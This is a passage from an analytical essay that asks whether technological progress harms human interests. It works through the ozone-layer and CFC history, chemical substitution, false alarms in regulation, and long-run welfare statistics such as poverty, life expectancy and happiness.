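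Of the three examples, antibiotic resistance comes closest to being an inherent cost. It follows from natural selection, so any society that used antibiotics would face it, whatever its laws. But resistance mostly reduces a very large benefit, so it doesn't show that technological progress inherently diverges from human interests. How fast it develops also depends on how much people use the drugs and what they use them for, and institutions can change both.

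Three famous cases can't show how common each pattern is. Needleman and Gee's chapter, for example, comes from the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), which was written to illustrate the harm caused by neglecting precaution.

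## Whether societies find and repair the harm in time

A delayed harm supports the tendency claim only if people fail to correct it. How well they correct it depends on how quickly they detect it, how quickly they then act, and how much of the damage heals afterwards.

Delay adds to the harm because successful products spread. Suppose a product does one unit of harm in its first year, and both its sales and the harm grow by 10% a year. If the government bans it after 20 years, it will have done about 57 units of harm, compared with about 443 after 40 years. Doubling the delay makes the total harm nearly eight times as large, even if the damage stops on the day of the ban.

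### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why such delays are hard to avoid. People can change a new technology cheaply, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, jobs and other technologies depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive. Writers on technology policy call this the *Collingridge dilemma*.

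Collingridge thought some control was still possible, and he advised people to expect mistakes and favour technologies that would be cheap to correct. For instance, a country unsure how much electricity it will need can adjust more easily if it builds small power stations quickly than if it spends ten years building a large one.

The two halves of the dilemma, early ignorance of the harm and later difficulty of change, don't always occur together. Leaded petrol stayed on sale for almost a century although scientists had warned about it before the first sale, so ignorance doesn't explain the delay. Synthetic fertiliser is a better example of the difficulty of change, since billions of people depended on it by the time researchers were regularly measuring the dead zones it causes. With CFCs, people were ignorant of the harm for decades, but change was easier than the dilemma suggests.

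### CFCs and the ozone layer

Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia, methyl chloride and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if the pipes leaked. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, whose laboratory had also discovered leaded petrol, helped find a safer family of gases, the CFCs. At a chemists' meeting in 1930 he inhaled a lungful of one and blew out a candle with it to show that it was neither poisonous nor flammable. Manufacturers later also used CFCs in air conditioners, foams and aerosol cans.

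CFCs are safe in a kitchen because they hardly react with anything, but for the same reason they survive long enough to reach the stratosphere. There, strong ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the reaction unchanged, so it can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts.

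In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could deplete the ozone layer. Nobody had yet measured such a loss, and manufacturers, led by DuPont, disputed the prediction. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before researchers had firmly established that CFCs caused this "ozone hole".

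The first version of the Montreal Protocol required countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. It also provided for regular scientific reviews, and governments soon tightened the limits. Rich countries ended nearly all CFC production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. Every country has ratified the treaty, and the UN's Ozone Secretariat, which administers it, says that countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

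| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the harm | First use around 1930 to the warning in 1974 | About 44 years |
| Acting on it | 1974 to the end of production in rich countries in 1996 | 22 years |
| Recovery | 1996 to about 2040 in most of the world, and about 2066 over the Antarctic | 44 to 70 years |

Recovery here means a return to 1980 ozone levels. The dates come from the 2022 edition of an assessment that WMO, the UN's weather agency, co-sponsors every four years. The full 2026 edition is due at the end of the year.

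The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor measure of progress. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. A year later, unusual winds around the Antarctic produced the seventh-largest hole in 48 years of monitoring. According to NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, that hole could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting gases were still at their 2000 peak. The level of those gases is a steadier measure. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that it has fallen about a third of the way back to where it was before the hole appeared.

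In a 2009 simulation by Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues, unregulated CFC use grew steadily and destroyed two thirds of the world's ozone by 2065.

### The replacements

Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with HFCs, which don't damage ozone but do trap heat. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that HFC use was growing by 10–15% a year in 2016, because HFCs were replacing older gases and people were buying more cooling equipment. Without controls, yearly emissions would have almost tripled between 2020 and 2050. In October 2016, governments meeting in Kigali agreed to cut HFCs by 80–85%, with final deadlines between 2036 and 2047. Of the Montreal Protocol's 198 parties, 175 have ratified the amendment. World production of HFCs peaked in 2023, and the Secretariat expects the cuts to prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

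The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, listed HFCs as greenhouse gases in 1997, so governments knew of the harm, but they took another 19 years to agree to phase the gases down. The switch from CFCs to HFCs still reduced the harm, because CFCs trap heat too. Over a century, a kilogram of HFC-134a, long the standard gas in car air conditioners, causes about an eighth as much warming as a kilogram of the CFC it replaced. Newer refrigerants may cause other problems. KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment* reports that campaigners worry about pollution from PFAS, a family of very persistent chemicals, some of which come from refrigerants.

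The treaty also has a loophole that lets factories make ozone-depleting chemicals as *feedstock*, meaning raw material for other chemicals. Negotiators allowed this because they assumed that only 0.5% would leak. In *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate the typical leak at 3.6%. Feedstock use also rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, partly to make the gases that replaced CFCs, according to Eos' *Repairing the ozone layer may take longer than expected*. Feedstock emissions are therefore roughly 19 times what they would be if use had stayed at its 2000 level and only 0.5% had leaked. Reimann and colleagues estimate that continued leaks at this rate could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years.

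Efforts to protect the ozone layer show a modest proxy failure. Governments judge compliance by the production and use of ozone-depleting chemicals that countries report, but the damage depends on how much reaches the air, so air samples are essential for checking the reports. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues showed that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries reported almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

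People still have refrigerators after the phase-out of CFCs, so having them did not require damaging the ozone layer. But CFCs were an unusually easy case. A few companies made most of the supply, and they could sell the substitutes too. DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Richer countries also pay into a fund that helps poorer ones switch. The fund will have $695 million for 2027–2029.

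Luck also helped. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. If industry had used bromine compounds on the same scale, a catastrophic ozone hole could have covered the whole world in the 1970s, before anyone was ready to respond.

### When the substitute has the same fault

In a *regrettable substitution*, manufacturers replace a harmful chemical with one that has similar faults. The standard example is bisphenol A (BPA), an ingredient of hard plastics, food-can linings and the coating on till receipts. It weakly mimics the hormone oestrogen, and animal studies have linked it to reproductive harm. The European Union banned it from baby bottles in 2011 and restricted it in receipts from 2020.

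Many firms switched from bisphenol A (BPA) to bisphenol S (BPS). BPS has the same pair of rings as BPA but a different link between them, so it can do much the same job. It also acts on hormones. Johanna Rochester and Ashley Bolden reviewed 32 laboratory and animal studies in 2015 and found that BPS and another substitute, BPF, were mostly about as potent as BPA. By 2012, Chunyang Liao and colleagues had found BPS in 81% of 315 urine samples from the United States and seven Asian countries.

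Shoppers used the label "BPA-free" as a proxy for safety, but a manufacturer could earn it without making the product safer. A ban on a single chemical has the same weakness. The European Union's 2024 ban on BPA in food packaging therefore also covers other bisphenols that regulators have classified as hazardous. The Montreal Protocol offers another solution, since its members meet every year and can add new chemicals, as they did with HFCs.

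It is less clear how much harm either bisphenol does at the levels most people absorb. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority cut its limit for safe daily intake of BPA by a factor of 20,000, but American regulators had long considered exposure from food safe.

### Why a list of disasters can't give a rate

BPA is a case in the second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, which also includes Needleman and Gee's history of leaded petrol. The European Environment Agency published the first volume in 2001 and drew 12 lessons from its 14 case studies. The lessons include monitoring long-term effects, comparing a technology with its alternatives and avoiding "paralysis by analysis". The second volume, from 2013, added cases such as mercury, tobacco smoke and the pesticide DDT. Most of the cases in both volumes are *false negatives*, in which someone gave an early warning but nobody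 took preventive action.

The editors picked the topics with advice from a board, members of the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy concerned with occupational and environmental health. They then looked for authors who had studied each case extensively, and other experts reviewed the chapters. This is a good way to learn how warnings get ignored, but it can't show how often warnings are right because the editors were looking for failures.

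The following figures, for 10,000 technologies, are invented.

| | Someone gave an early warning | Nobody gave a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously harmful | 80 | 20 |
| Harmless | 800 | 9,100 |

Only 80 of the 880 warnings, or about 9%, were right. A historian who studied only the 100 harmful technologies couldn't learn this. The historian would find early warnings in 80% of cases, and might conclude that governments should act whenever someone gives a warning. The histories of those technologies would be the same if there had been 80 false warnings instead of 800, which would have made half of all warnings right. The historian also couldn't learn that only 1% of all the technologies did serious harm.

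Nobody has filled in this table for real technologies. In 2020 Zhanyun Wang and colleagues counted more than 350,000 chemicals and mixtures that companies had registered for production and use. Researchers have tested only a small share of them thoroughly, so some that look harmless may belong in the top row.

### False alarms

The opposite mistake is a *false positive*, in which a government acts against a risk that turns out not to exist. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, searched the literature and interviewed experts for alleged examples. They found 88 but accepted only four as genuine:

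- *Southern corn leaf blight*: American farmers planted too much maize in 1971 because they expected the disease to destroy much of the crop.
- *Swine flu*: the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people in 1976 against an epidemic that never came, and the vaccine caused a rare paralysing illness in several hundred of them.
- *Saccharin*: regulators moved against this sweetener in 1977 because it gave rats bladder cancer, through a process that later research found doesn't apply to people.
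- *Food irradiation*: American authorities were reluctant to allow a treatment that kills germs in food.

*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the second *Late lessons* volume, reviews 88 alleged false alarms. It counts a case as a false alarm only if a regulator acted and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the suspected risk was absent. It classifies about a third of the cases as real risks, including acid rain, which some critics had dismissed, although a US government review found that it had damaged mountain forests. In another third the evidence was still unsettled, and most of the others either led to no regulation or were cases that critics had judged too narrowly.

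The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of environmental regulation, objected in an article on Cambridge Network that this definition makes false alarms hard to find. The researchers judged the level of confidence themselves, and they counted some cases, such as genetically modified crops, as unsettled.

The objection has some merit. Hansen and Tickner themselves mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. If proof of safety is that rare, an alarm can remain "unsettled" for decades without any good evidence of harm. The definition also excludes alarms that did damage without leading to regulation. In 1998 a small study, since retracted, suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Many parents refused the vaccine and measles outbreaks followed, but Hansen and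 Tickner don't count the case because no government banned the vaccine.

Still, critics of regulation had put these cases forward as false alarms, and about a third were real dangers. This is good evidence that such critics often dismiss risks too quickly. The rate of 4 in 88 can't be applied to precautionary regulations in general, because the examples came mostly from a few books and articles and were not a random sample.

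### The cost of waiting

Precaution can also cause deaths by delaying a useful product. These deaths are even harder to see than harms that appear later, because nobody can identify the people the product would have saved.

Golden Rice is a well-known example. Scientists genetically modified it to supply vitamin A, because a lack of the vitamin blinds and kills children in poor countries. In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of life because of the delay in introducing the rice since 2002. But this estimate assumes the rice was ready to grow in 2002. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that poor yields, which breeders were still trying to fix, had delayed the rice more than its opponents had. Still, if regulation and opposition caused even a tenth of the estimated loss, they took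 about 140,000 years of life.

Hansen and Tickner think that carefully designed precaution can stimulate innovation, even when the risk turns out not to be real. Whether it does depends on what the rule leaves people free to do. The limits on CFCs gave chemists a reason to find other refrigerants, while a long wait for permission to grow a crop mainly delays its benefits.

A government that becomes more cautious without better evidence will allow fewer harmful technologies but block more harmless ones. In the invented table, acting on every warning would stop 80 harmful technologies and 800 harmless ones. Better evidence can reduce both errors, because it helps separate the 80 from the 800 and may reveal some of the 20 harms that nobody had predicted.

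Even the Montreal Protocol's members find monitoring hard to organise. At their meeting in November 2026, they discussed measurements of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, that don't match the emissions countries report. The Ozone Secretariat says they also acknowledged gaps in the monitoring network, especially in the global South, but could not agree on terms for new stations.

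## Whether people have become better off

Records of how people live are a better test of progress as a whole than histories of single technologies. If technology had diverged from human interests for generations, and corrections had mostly come too late, people today should be worse off than their ancestors, or should at least have stopped becoming better off. What counts as worse off depends on what human interests are.

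### What it means to be better off

Well-being is what makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers usually sort accounts of it into three families, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains. According to hedonism, a life goes well if it contains more pleasure than pain. According to desire theories, it goes well if the person gets what they want. According to objective-list theories, some things, such as health, knowledge and freedom, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

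Each account requires different evidence. A hedonist would ask people how they feel from day to day. A desire theorist would look at what people choose and how satisfied they are with their lives, while an objective list theorist would count years of health or schooling. The goal in Goodhart's law is whatever people value, which fits a desire theory most closely. The three accounts often agree, since most people want to be healthy and enjoy being healthy. But a mother who takes a stressful job to pay for her children's education may be getting what she most wants while feeling worse.

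Animals make it harder to judge whether progress has been good overall. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most common view is that a single account of well-being covers every individual whose life can go well or badly, including animals. Farmers now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, mostly chickens, and many of them spend their lives in crowded sheds. If a chicken's suffering counts even a little, factory farming could outweigh much of what people have gained. That would be a reason to doubt that progress has been good overall, but it would show a divergence from human interests only to the extent that people care about animals. The claim does cover future people, because they will be human, but nobody has statistics on them.

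### Longer, richer and mostly safer lives

| Measure | Earlier | Recent |
|---|---|---|
| Children who die before age five, worldwide | about 43% in 1800, 9% in 1990 | just under 4% in 2024 |
| Life expectancy at birth, worldwide | about 32 years in 1900 | 73.3 years in 2024 |
| Share of people in extreme poverty, worldwide | about 60% in 1950 | about 10% in 2026 |
| Hours per worker per year, Germany | about 3,280 in 1870 | about 1,350 in 2017 |
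| Homicides per 100,000 people per year, western Europe | roughly 20 to 40 in the late Middle Ages | about 1 |

The oldest figures are rough reconstructions, but the changes are far larger than any plausible error. The recent life expectancy figure comes from the United Nations.

Child deaths have kept falling, though more slowly. According to UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026), the under-five death rate has fallen by 60% since 1990. It fell by 3.9% a year between 2000 and 2015 but has fallen by only 1.5% a year since. In 2024, 4.9 million children died before their fifth birthday. The estimates are weakest for low-income countries, which have 31% of these deaths but supply only 14% of the data.

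Extreme poverty means living on less than $3 a day, adjusted for local prices. Mahler (2026), in *Extreme Poverty*, had to extrapolate the 1950 figure from economic growth, but household surveys cover recent decades well. According to the World Bank's *Poverty*, the number of people in extreme poverty fell from around 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026. China accounts for much of this fall, but Our World in Data (2026) calculates that the share of people in extreme poverty outside China also fell, from 33% in 1990 to 12% in 2025.

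This progress has stopped. According to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026), the global poverty rate is the same as in 2019, and 243 million fewer people would be poor if poverty had kept falling at its 2000–2013 pace. Mahler estimates that the rate will rise to around 15% by 2050 if every country stays on its present path, partly because the population is growing about five times faster in poor countries than elsewhere.

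Working hours fell over the long run in every rich country for which the economic historians Michael Huberman and Chris Minns collected figures. Part of the fall reflects the spread of part-time work. The fall also looks larger than it would from an earlier starting date, because hours in England had risen considerably during the early Industrial Revolution. Industrial technology seems to have gone with longer hours for about a century. Hours fell later, partly because of unions and labour laws.

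The record on violence is good for homicide but much less clear for war. The Second World War killed roughly 3% of the people then alive, while organised violence killed about 0.002% in 2024. But the Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 conflicts involving a state that year, the most since its records began in 1946. War deaths also have a heavy-tailed distribution, with a few enormous wars accounting for most of them, so a long quiet spell is weak evidence about what will follow. The statistician Aaron Clauset calculated in 2018 that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before anyone could confidently distinguish it from luck.

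### Are people more satisfied?

Longer and richer lives are gains on most lists, but people might not experience them as better. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, yet Americans in general had not become happier as the country grew richer. This became known as the *Easterlin paradox*. He suggested that people judge their income against their neighbours', so a rise in everyone's income leaves them feeling much as before. If he is right, economic growth resembles the heavy cars, because each person gains by getting ahead of others but not everyone can do so at once.

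Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged the paradox in 2008 with data from many more countries. They found that people in richer countries were clearly more satisfied, and that satisfaction rose with the logarithm of income. Going from $1,000 to $2,000 a year therefore brings roughly the same gain in satisfaction as going from $20,000 to $40,000. A graph of satisfaction against income, without the logarithm, looks almost flat among rich countries, which may be why earlier researchers thought that money had stopped mattering. Stevenson and Wolfers also found that satisfaction had risen with income in most of Europe, and in Japan once they allowed for changes in the survey questions. They accepted that the United States was an exception.

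Easterlin replied that life satisfaction rises and falls with income through booms and recessions, but that the link disappears over ten years or more. His best example is China, where income per person rose at least fourfold between 1990 and 2010. Life satisfaction fell for about the first decade, as state firms laid off workers and the safety net shrank, and then recovered to roughly its starting level.

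The survey question makes it hard to tell whether people have become happier. The usual version, which Scientific American quotes, asks people to place themselves on a ladder from 0 to 10 whose top is "the best possible life for you". Someone whose life has improved, but who can now imagine a much better one, may choose the same step as before. Surveys can't easily distinguish this from a failure to become happier. They also question only living people, so their averages don't account for how long people live. Two countries could both average 6 out of 10 even if people live for 73 years in one and 32 in the other, which gives the first group more than twice as many years at that level.

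Even if Easterlin is right that growth has failed to raise satisfaction, progress would be doing less good than it could rather than making people worse off.

The latest figures are mixed. Gallup, whose polls supply the data for the World Happiness Report, says that happiness has risen in more countries than it has fallen in since 2006–2010, and that in most countries people under 25 are happier than that age group was 20 years ago. The World Happiness Report (2026) finds that people feel positive emotions twice as often as negative ones. Anger has become less frequent everywhere, but worry has become more common among the young.

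The main exception is young people in North America and Western Europe, who are much less happy than they were 15 years ago. Many people blame social media. Among 15-year-olds in 47 countries, life satisfaction was highest at low rates of social media use, although unhappy teenagers may also turn to their phones more. Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026) note in *Executive summary* that young people elsewhere use social media just as much, but their happiness has not declined relative to adults'. If social media is to blame, something about these richer countries must make it more harmful there.

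### Are the indicators proxies too?

The psychologist Steven Pinker sees records like these as strong evidence of improvement. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he surveys health, wealth, safety, knowledge and happiness, and credits the gains to reason, science and humanism. The Consilience Project replies that writers like Pinker choose a few narrow metrics from a much more ambiguous set, and so repeat the mistake they should be checking for, which is treating narrow measures as proof that people are better off.

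The indicators are proxies, but child survival is hard to raise without making people better off. A child who lives to five has gained by any list of goods that includes health, has got what nearly every parent wants, and will usually have more good experiences than bad. The poverty rate is easier to distort. The United Nations has made ending extreme poverty a target, and a government could improve its figures by lifting people from just below the poverty line to just above it.

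The World Bank's revisions have hardly made the trend in extreme poverty look better. Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) explains that the Bank raised its extreme poverty line from $2.15 to $3 a day in June 2025. This added 125 million people to the count, even though new data showed that the poorest tenth of the world could buy 16% more than researchers had thought.

The Consilience Project writes that, with a poverty line of $6.85 a day, there has been "almost no reduction in poverty over the last thirty years". The World Bank's *A higher standard of poverty in a changing world* has figures that can be used to check this claim. The number of people above the line is the world population minus the number below it.

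| At $6.85 a day | 1990 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People below the line | 3.7 billion | 3.5 billion |
| People above the line | about 1.6 billion | about 4.6 billion |
| Share above the line | about a third | 56% |

The claim is true of the number of poor people but not of their share of the population. The essay's remark that about as many people are extremely poor now as in 1800 is also true only of the number. The world had about a billion people then, and most of them were poor, so the share has fallen since.

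Much higher lines give a bleaker picture. About 80% of people live below $30 a day, which is roughly where rich countries set their own lines. Sterck (2025), in *How Many Days to Get a Dollar?*, avoids choosing a line by defining a person's poverty as 1 divided by their daily income, which is the number of days they need to get a dollar. World poverty is then the average of this number over everyone:

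P = (1/n) × (1/y₁ + 1/y₂ + … + 1/yₙ)

where y is each person's daily income and n is the number of people. If one person gets $1 a day and another $10, the average is 0.55 days. Doubling the poorer person's income cuts it to 0.3, while doubling the richer person's cuts it only to 0.525, so the measure gives most weight to the poorest. By this measure world poverty fell by 55% between 1990 and 2024, from about half a day to five hours.

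The anthropologist Jason Hickel, a prominent critic of the optimists, accepts that poor people's incomes have risen. In an article on Resilience, he objects that they have not risen enough, and that progress is getting worse when one compares poverty with the world's capacity to end it. Rising incomes don't refute his argument that progress falls short of what it could achieve.

The critics have a stronger case about the distant past. Phenomenal World's *Gap Progression* quotes the economist Branko Milanovic, who agrees that nineteenth-century income figures leave out much of what people grew or gathered for themselves, and that estimates of how income was distributed are guesses. Optimists also often ignore the people whom industrialisation coerced or killed. These objections don't affect the finding that poverty has fallen since 1990.

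**Life expectancy.** The essay notes that much of the rise comes from fewer infant deaths, and doubts that people spend the extra years in good health. Fewer infant deaths are themselves an improvement, and people who survive infancy also live longer. In England and Wales, a five-year-old could expect to live to about 55 in 1841 and can now expect to reach about 82. For a 50-year-old, the figure rose from about 71 to 83. The World Health Organization estimates that between 2000 and 2019 world life expectancy rose by more than six years and healthy life expectancy by more than five. Most of the added time was therefore healthy, although people also spend about a year longer in poor health.

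American life expectancy fell after 2014, as the essay says, and fell sharply in the pandemic. It then recovered to a record 79.0 years in 2024. But that is almost no gain over a decade, and a rich country could surely have done better.

The essay says that happiness scores have been declining for decades and argues that people's desire to live would be growing if civilisation were really improving. This is a fair test. The suicide rate has risen among American children and teenagers, but the Global Burden of Disease project estimates that the age-adjusted global rate fell by about 40% between 1990 and 2021. The essay's description fits young people in some rich countries quite well, but it is a poor description of the world as a whole.

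The reply is strongest on education. It is easy to raise school enrolment without teaching anyone much. Counterview's *World Bank* (2026) reports a World Bank study which found that human capital, meaning the health, learning and skills people can use at work, had declined in two-thirds of poorer countries even as incomes rose. Far more people can read than in 1900, but recent schooling is a plausible case of proxy failure.

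### How much of the gain came from technology

A rise in welfare alongside new technology doesn't prove that technology caused it. In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston compared life expectancy in countries that had the same income in different decades. People in the 1960s lived much longer at a given income than people in the 1930s had. He concluded that rising incomes explained only 10–25% of the world's gain in life expectancy over that period. The rest came from other changes, including vaccines, insecticides and public health campaigns.

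Vaccination is the best-measured case. Andrew Shattock and colleagues estimated in 2024 that vaccines had prevented 154 million deaths since 1974, about 94 million of them from measles, and accounted for 40% of the fall in infant mortality over that period. They compared actual history with a simulation in which nobody was vaccinated, so the estimates depend on how many children die in the simulation.

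Much of this gain depended on politics as well as science. A measles vaccine had existed since 1963, yet in 1974 fewer than 5% of infants in poor countries received routine vaccines. That year the World Health Organization began a programme to reach all children, and governments and donors paid for most of the doses. Saving most of the 94 million lives required both the vaccine and the programme, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of them technology saved. The case shows that technology can serve people extremely well, but it is weak evidence that the pursuit of profit makes it do so.

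Such estimates can also change. In 2005 David Cutler and Grant Miller credited clean water with nearly half of the fall in deaths in large American cities between 1900 and 1936. Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees later corrected errors in the data and studied more cities. They found that water treatment had not contributed substantially to the fall.

Child deaths today seem to result more from weak institutions than from missing inventions. WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026) says that proven, low-cost measures and good health care could prevent most of them. UNICEF projects that 17.4 million fewer young children would die by 2030 if every country had the average death rates of rich ones. Similarly, Mahler finds that 33 of the 43 countries not on course to cut extreme poverty to 10% by 2050 suffer from conflict, poor economic management or serious corruption.

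Much of the gain has come from vaccines, antibiotics and synthetic fertiliser. This makes it hard to believe, as a critic could argue, that technology has been doing net harm all along and that law and public health have hidden it. But the benefits depend on institutions that get technology to people, and those institutions can weaken.

### Bills that have not arrived

The Consilience Project also argues that present progress "borrows from the future". Partha Dasgupta's 2021 review for the British Treasury offers a way to check this. Between 1992 and 2014, the value of produced capital per person, such as roads and machines, doubled, and human capital per person rose by about 13%. Natural capital per person, such as forests, fisheries and soils, fell by nearly 40%. Whether people's descendants will be worse off depends on how far the added produced and human capital can replace the lost natural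 capital. Better machines can make up for some poor soil, but nobody knows how to replace a collapsed fishery or a stable climate.

Growth also protects people from some of the damage it causes. The World Bank estimates that the share of people at high risk from climate hazards fell from one in three in 2010 to one in six in 2024, as more people gained basic services and social protection. But the calculation holds the share of people exposed to hazards fixed, so it leaves out any increase in exposure from warming. The Bank also estimates that the growth needed to end extreme poverty would add less than 5% to global emissions, so the most valuable part of future growth need not be the most damaging.

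By most measures, technological progress has not made people worse off so far, but these measures can't account for harms that have yet to appear. A survey of living standards in 1970 would have counted refrigerators and aerosol cans as gains, without including the damage that CFCs were doing to the ozone layer.

Life expectancy has risen by more than 20 years since 1950. Covid-19 reduced it by about two years, according to estimates that Fox News reports, and it had recovered by 2023. To cancel the gain since 1950, deferred costs would have to reduce life expectancy by about ten times as much as Covid-19 did, and permanently. Ordinary pollution is unlikely to do that, though a global catastrophe could.

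## The argument that side effects are harmful by default

The record of human welfare doesn't support the inherence claim, the view that progress as such drifts away from human interests, so its defenders need a general reason to expect harm. The most direct one holds that any new technology will do more damage than good through its side effects unless something prevents it. The argument has four premises:

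1. *Narrow design*: people design a technology with a simplified model of the world and for a narrow purpose.
2. *Spillover*: the technology changes many things outside that purpose.
3. *Tuning*: those things were in a state that people had reason to value, so unplanned changes tend to make them worse.
4. *No compensation*: neither the intended benefit nor later correction makes up the loss.

The physicist Mark Buchanan argues for the premises about narrow design and spillover in *Why does technology create new problems for each one it solves?* (The Guardian, 2025). The Consilience Project argues for all four premises at different points in its essay on progress.

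### Simplified models

Buchanan takes his explanation from the anthropologist Sander van der Leeuw. People who face a problem build a mental model of part of the world and use it to find a solution. The solution often works, but the technology also affects things the model left out. Better fishing equipment fed more people and then wiped out fish populations. The chemicals in non-stick pans have spread almost everywhere.

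His most striking example is the investor Marc Andreessen's hope that clean energy will become plentiful enough for everyone on Earth to use 1,000 times as much as people in rich countries use now. But nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, however clean its source. Buchanan says using that much energy would warm the planet about 30 times faster than at present and kill everyone within a few years. A simple calculation also gives a factor of about 30. If 8 billion people each used 1,000 times 6 kilowatts, they would release about 94 watts for every square metre of the Earth's surface, while the greenhouse gases and other pollutants that people have added to the air so far have a warming effect of about 3 watts per square metre.

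Andreessen's plan left out something basic, as the narrow design premise predicts. But a physicist found the omission with a short calculation before anyone had built anything, so other people may notice what a designer overlooks.

Nobody has a complete model of the world, so every technology is designed narrowly. But narrow design explains only some of the harm, since the companies that sold leaded petrol ignored warnings they already had.

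Spillover is also hard to deny. People use a technology in every way its design allows, including ways its makers never considered. The Consilience Project gives the example of Twitter, which its founders designed for short public messages and propagandists then filled with automated accounts. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Gremlin in the Machine*, the historian Edward Tenner thinks new technologies nearly always have unforeseen effects that cause trouble, but he rejects the idea that technology is an irresistible force.

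These two premises establish at most the weak claim, that technologies often have harmful side effects. An accidental change could also be an improvement, and the argument needs the tuning premise to rule this out.

### Tuned and untuned systems

The argument that human bodies are tuned to the environment they evolved in is strongest for chemicals. The Consilience Project points out that this environment contained no synthetic chemicals. More than 279 million chemical substances are now known. Regulators set exposure limits for one chemical at a time, and the Consilience Project says no test can show what hundreds of them do together, even if each is within its limit.

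A hypothetical machine has 20 dials, each with one best setting. Each step away from a dial's best setting lowers the machine's score by one point. Someone who knows nothing about the machine turns every dial by one step, tossing a coin to decide the direction. The owner may then turn back any dial whose movement lowered the score.

| Machine | Average change after the stranger's turns | Average change after the owner's corrections |
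|---|---|---|
| Every dial starts at its best setting | −20 | 0 |
| Half the dials start at their best setting | −10 | +5 |
| No dial starts at its best setting | 0 | +10 |

The middle column partly supports the Consilience Project's argument. Random changes never help on average, and they do harm if even a few dials are well set, so a society that ignores side effects shouldn't expect them to be good for it overall. But in a badly set machine the expected harm is zero, and an owner who keeps only the changes that happen to help benefits overall.

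The size of the change also matters. If the stranger turns each dial by four steps, a dial that began one step from its best setting ends up three or five steps away, which lowers the score by three points on average. A large enough change can therefore do harm even where things were far from perfect.

How well the premise holds depends on what tuned the system that a technology disturbs, and for what purpose. Natural selection has tuned the body's chemistry very finely, so a substance that interferes with it at random is much more likely to do harm than good. For the same reason, most genetic mutations that noticeably affect an animal's survival are harmful. But selection favours leaving descendants rather than living long or happily, and it has left people with dangerous childbirth and failing joints. A chemical's absence from the ancestral environment also doesn't show that it is harmful,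 since useful chemicals such as anaesthetics were absent too. Chemists choose a drug from thousands of candidates because it helps, so its main effect isn't random.

The argument is weaker for ecosystems than for bodies. Each species has adapted to living among the others, but no process has selected whole ecosystems for their usefulness to people. The malaria parasite, for example, is well adapted but harms people. The main reason to fear disturbing nature is that people have adapted to it. Farmers plant crops that suit the present rainfall, and many cities stand just above the present sea level. Large warming or cooling would therefore be harmful, even if the old climate was not the best one.

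Customs are harder to judge. Some, such as grandparents helping to raise children, have lasted because they work, but others, such as slavery, lasted because they suited the people in power.

The tuning premise is weakest for conditions that nothing ever tuned for human welfare. For example, the conditions behind the child mortality of 1800 were not well tuned before inventions disturbed them. The premise is close to Neth's condition of Actual Balance, which can also hold for one starting point and fail for another.

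### Unplanned benefits

If many conditions were poor to begin with, some technologies should have had large benefits that nobody planned. The bicycle is an example. In *Technology - STILL not the problem*, Timandra Harkness notes that it widened working-class people's social circles and gave them more choice of marriage partners. She cites a 1969 study of marriages in rural Dorset. Bicycles also let many women travel alone, and in 1896 the American campaigner Susan B. Anthony said that cycling had done more to emancipate women than anything else in the world.

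One could object that meeting people is part of what transport is for. The measles vaccine is a clearer case. In 2015 Michael Mina and colleagues found evidence that measles damages the immune system's memory of other diseases, leaving children more vulnerable to them for two to three years. They estimated that before vaccination, measles may have contributed to up to half of all childhood deaths from infectious disease. The vaccine's developers were trying to prevent measles, but if Mina and colleagues are right, the vaccine also prevented a great many deaths from other infections. It took about half a century for anyone to realise how many, so a benefit can be as slow to come to light as the harm from leaded petrol was.

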